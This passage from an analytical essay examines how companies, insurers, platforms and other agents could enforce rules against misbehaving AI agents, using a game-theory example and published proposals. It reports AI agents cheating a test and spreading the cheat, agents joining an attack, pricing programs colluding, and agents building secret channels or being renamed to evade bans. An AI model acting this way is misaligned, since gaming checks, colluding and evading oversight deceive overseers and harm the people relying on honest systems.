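An example with made-up numbers shows how these effects combine. Ten enforcers decide independently whether to cut off a violator, and at least five must act to stop it. Each one that acts loses 1 unit, even if too few others join. If enough act, all ten gain 5 units, including those that did nothing.

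An enforcer changes the outcome only if exactly four of the other nine act. If each of them acts with probability p, the chance of this is

126p⁴(1 − p)⁵,

where 126 is the number of ways to choose four enforcers out of nine. Acting pays if this chance is above 0.2, because the gain is five times the cost.

If each of the other enforcers acts with probability p = 0.5, the chance of being decisive is 0.246. An enforcer who acts then gives up 1 to gain 1.23 on average, so acting is worthwhile. If p is 0.2, the chance falls to 0.066 and the average gain to 0.33, which is too little to justify acting. Enforcers who expect little from each other will therefore do nothing, which makes their expectation correct.

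The tipping point is at a p of about 0.33. Above it, acting becomes more common until p reaches about 0.56, where an additional enforcer is too likely to be unnecessary. At that level, enough enforcers act 77% of the time. Unlike in the volunteer's dilemma, a lone enforcer ends up worse off and achieves nothing, so if nobody acts, that can continue indefinitely.

| Change to the example | Acting pays if each of the others acts with probability |
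|---|---|
| None | 0.33 to 0.56 |
| Eight enforcers needed instead of five | 0.64 to 0.89 |
| Retaliation raises the cost of acting from 1 to 2 | Never |
| The violator pays 1 to each enforcer that does nothing | Never |

Smaller payments would also work. When five enforcers are needed, the chance of being decisive never exceeds 0.26, so the average gain from acting never exceeds 1.30. A payment slightly above 0.3 would make every enforcer prefer to do nothing. The violator could pay off all ten with just over 3 units in total, although stopping it would be worth 50 units to them collectively.

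If five particular enforcers instead know that the job is theirs, each is certain to be decisive and gains 4 units by acting. They would still act if retaliation doubled the cost. The violator would have to offer one of them more than 4 units to do nothing, and even then one of the five idle enforcers could take its place.

The example exaggerates the risk of stalling because it treats enforcement as all or nothing. Three providers that cut off an agent might slow it down even if they could not stop it, so acting early would not be completely wasted. But the example does show that enforcers need either less to lose by acting or a reliable way to know who else will act. Those who doubt that enforcement would stall mainly argue that AI agents and the companies around them can have one or both.

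### Automatic sanctions

A program can block an agent immediately, without anyone having to investigate, argue with or confront it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs learned by trial and error to keep prices high together. The researchers then reduced a program's reward whenever its price rose above the market average. Collusion fell sharply, and almost disappeared when the penalty was large.

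The researchers controlled the programs' rewards, so nobody in the simulation lost anything by imposing that penalty. A company doesn't control the rewards of another company's agent. To punish that agent, it has to withhold something, and automation doesn't reduce the revenue it loses by doing so.

Automatic sanctions also involve mistakes. Suppose 100 of 100,000 agents are breaking a rule, and a checking program catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the honest agents. It will flag 95 violators and 999 honest agents. The platform can then either cut off about ten honest agents for every violator or pay people to review each case. False reports like those in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations could make this worse, because competitors would file them against each other.

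If several enforcers rely on the same model, they may all make the same mistake, and an innocent agent could lose all its trading partners within seconds. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), which proposes rules for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, warns that copies of one model are not independent judges. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) raises a similar concern about markets in which every program reacts alike, citing the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when US markets plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

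An appeal would help the innocent agent, but it would bring back some of the effort of enforcement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that contracts name arbitrators and allow time to cancel large commitments, but notes that this works only at human speed. Automatic sanctions therefore take little effort for clear violations, such as a missed payment, but much more for violations that require judgement.

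Enforcers could also become too strict. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may stop cooperating in useful ways if they face penalties for anything that resembles collusion.

### Binding threats

People who promise to punish often change their minds when the time comes. A company can instead write its threat into a program that acts without further approval. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that agents could use smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, to make enforceable promises.

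Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, designs an economy for AI agents in which participants put up a stake in advance and lose it if they break the rules. Nobody has to take money from a powerful member by force, which was the problem that the punishment funds in the laboratory left unsolved.

A conditional contract would be especially useful to the ten enforcers. Each could agree to cut off the violator, and the contract would take effect only when five had signed. No one would then suffer losses from a failed attempt, and no one could bluff, so the group would not need signals that members sacrifice something to send, as in Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model.

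Each of the ten enforcers could still leave the signing to five others. The contract could remove this temptation by requiring all ten signatures, since any enforcer that refused would then block the contract and leave itself worse off. But this gives each enforcer a veto, so the violator needs to bribe only one. Requiring eight signatures would still let two enforcers free ride, but the violator would have to bribe three to block the contract.

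Binding threats have other weaknesses. A stake binds only those who put one up, and a powerful agent will put one up only if it needs something the other members provide. A company that controls its own program can rewrite it, or quietly add an exception for its best customer. A program that imposes penalties without exception will also punish honest mistakes, which village guards often excused.

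### Records of who kept trading

Enforcing a metanorm requires seeing who failed to punish, and digital records make this easier. If a registry has revoked an agent's permission to operate and a company keeps trading with it, the company's logs will show when each deal took place.

This works only if the agent keeps the same identity. Idowu and colleagues explain that a developer could respond to a ban on "Model A" by changing 1% of its parameters and releasing it as "Model A.1". Trading partners could then claim to be dealing with a different agent. Johnson's rules make a fresh start less attractive by giving all newcomers, including honest ones, the least voting weight and no right to review others' work until they have a record.

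Kolt (2026), who applies the law of agency to AI, doubts that monitoring will work well on agents that make decisions very quickly, on a large scale, and in ways people can't interpret. This is a serious problem when deciding whether an agent broke a rule, but less so when deciding whether a company traded with an agent that others had already judged.

Kamei and Putterman's experiment showed that even a perfect record doesn't ensure that anyone will act on it. The record also shows who punished, so the violator knows whom to retaliate against.

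Every company also has reasons to underreport incidents, as an opinion article in Observer by an adviser to companies notes. The article proposes that no agent should be able to alter the only authoritative record of what it did. It recommends copying the banks, which since 2002 have pooled records of fraud, system failures and other losses through an association called ORX. Its banking database now contains more than a million events. ORX's records are anonymous, which probably makes banks more willing to share them. Companies could learn from anonymous records what kinds of agents cause trouble, but not which companies ignored it.

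### Enforcers strong enough to act alone

If one company has the means to stop an agent and a large enough stake in doing so, enforcement doesn't depend on the others. This will often be the case, because cloud computing and advanced models come from a small number of companies. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Enforcement would then work within each platform but stall between them.

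A large stake can also give a company a reason to do nothing. Suppose one provider in the ten-enforcer example could stop the violator alone and would gain 5 units by doing so. If it earns 8 units from the violator's business, it will keep the customer, and the other nine will miss out on a combined 45 units.

Large providers also choose which rules to enforce. They have good reason to remove an agent that steals from their customers, and less reason to remove one that brings in customers by deceiving the public. If a provider built the agent, punishing it openly could mean admitting liability. And if a provider itself breaks the rules, smaller companies that rely on it would find it hard to object.

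### Conditions in contracts and insurance

Buyers and insurers can enforce a rule while protecting themselves. The Observer article urges large banks, health systems and retailers to demand that companies selling AI agents give them independent test results, access to evidence after an incident, and the right to suspend an agent that fails. The buyer gains directly from these terms, and the seller pays most of the cost of meeting them.

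Insurers have a similar interest, since they pay when something goes wrong. They made multi-factor authentication (logging in with more than a password) a condition of cyber insurance, and companies adopted it to stay insured. According to the article, the same process is beginning with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that requires independent audits and that insurers are using to write policies.

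Of these arguments, this one best answers the second-order problem, because it doesn't ask anyone to punish at a loss. It still depends on enough buyers and insurers keeping to the same terms. An insurer can win customers by requiring less of them, and companies may prefer a weak standard that everyone can pass. Antitrust law also limits what competitors can agree on, so ten buyers that jointly refuse to deal with a seller may end up in court. In the illustration, that legal risk would make acting more expensive for the companies that coordinate.

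Contracts also leave out people who never signed one. *How to Count AIs* gives the examples of a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle and a neighbour whose property an autonomous drone damages. Neither could have refused to deal with the agent. And a rich agent may decide it doesn't need insurance. To protect outsiders, a state has to make someone liable for the harm, which gives that person a reason to insure and to accept the insurer's conditions.

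### Other AI agents as enforcers

AI agents could watch each other faster than people can, and some evidence suggests they will. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports on a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on mathematical conjectures. Within an hour, some found a way to cheat the test and shared it with the rest. Other agents then audited false proofs, warned their peers, organised boycotts, filed complaints and proposed fixes without human prompting.

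These agents did more than the complainers on Moltbook, because checking another agent's proof takes effort they could have spent on their own conjectures. They also had legitimate channels for objecting, which the agents in the Hugging Face attack lacked. The DeepMind researchers argue that developers should provide and monitor such channels, because agents without them will make secret ones.

But the cheat had spread through the same channels. Objectors may not outnumber the cheaters or be able to stop them, and in the Hugging Face attack most of the active agents joined in. Adding more agents as enforcers doesn't help if they share the violator's aims.

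One way to divide such a group is to reward the first member that reports it. Idowu and colleagues take the idea from competition law. In 2016 the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion, but MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel, so it gained privately from a report that also benefited the public. A platform could likewise give immunity to the first agent that reports a conspiracy and smaller benefits to those that report later.

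This requires an authority strong enough to impose the penalty that the reporter escapes, and agents that care more about their own penalties than about the shared aim. The agents that took risks for each other during the Hugging Face attack may have been harder to divide.

### Who would pay for the published proposals

Several proposals leave enforcement to whoever runs the system. In Johnson's, a central program applies graduated sanctions, from a warning to a ban. Idowu and colleagues suggest three levels of exclusion, in which an agent first loses access to valuable deals, then is suspended from the system for a fixed time, and finally is banned permanently. The DeepMind researchers also recommend graduated sanctions for groups of agents. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, adapts Ostrom's principles to companies that use AI agents, where the company can enforce the rules.

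An operator that pays for enforcement and gains from an orderly system has little reason to stall. But these schemes avoid the problem of distributed enforcement by putting someone in charge, and they don't reach an agent that can leave. There is also little evidence that they work. Johnson tested the wider set of rules in a simulation with 100 agents, but the simulation never used the sanctions.

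Graduated sanctions may also work less well on AI agents than on Ostrom's villagers, who could learn from a small first fine. As Johnson notes, many agents keep no memory between interactions, so the system has to restrict what a punished agent can do instead of relying on it to learn. A warning to such an agent can work only if its owner reads it.

Ruan's proposal would shift the burden of enforcement to members, who would lock up money in advance as stakes and support a system of enforcement agents and courts. This is a form of pool punishment, and it could deal with second-order free riders by making payment a condition of entry. But members would have to trust the agents and courts to judge fairly. The design is untested, and Ruan works for the foundation behind the token that members would use.

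In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose dividing enforcement among trading partners. A registry would tie every agent to a person or company, and computers would check contract terms as the agent acts. Once an agent's authority had been revoked, each trading partner's own system would refuse to deal with it.

Having companies refuse to deal with an agent that has lost its authority may be the most promising proposal for distributed enforcement, because each company has its own reason to refuse, even if the agent has only ever harmed other people. A company that deals with such an agent may find that nobody will honor the agent's promises. Each refusal takes only an automatic check, and no company has to wonder whether others will also refuse.

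The difficult decision comes earlier, when someone has to revoke the agent's authority. An owner that profits from the agent won't want to, and an outside official who does it may face the retaliation alone. Blycha and colleagues want governments to help provide the registry, so taxes or compulsory fees could pay for that official. They list participants outside the system among its limits, and leave open who would govern the registry and how well it would work. Telling outsiders that an agent has lost its authority would also depend on legislation, so a powerful agent could look for partners in countries without it.

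Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue for action with a story about 100 fishing boats. A radio warning reports whales, and 90 boats turn back. The other 10 carry on and return with a catch, so fewer crews may obey the next warning. They say AI agents will soon be in the same position, but without a harbourmaster, fines or reputations. They call for as much investment in the conditions under which agents interact as in the behaviour of each model.

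The comparison is too pessimistic about agents with known owners, since California could sue the owner. It also describes first-order free riding. A harbourmaster would solve that problem for the crews, but they would then face the second-order problem of who pays his wages. With 90 honest crews and only ten offenders, a small fee from each honest crew might be enough. Hiring him would be much harder if the ten offenders also owned the harbour and sold everyone their fuel.
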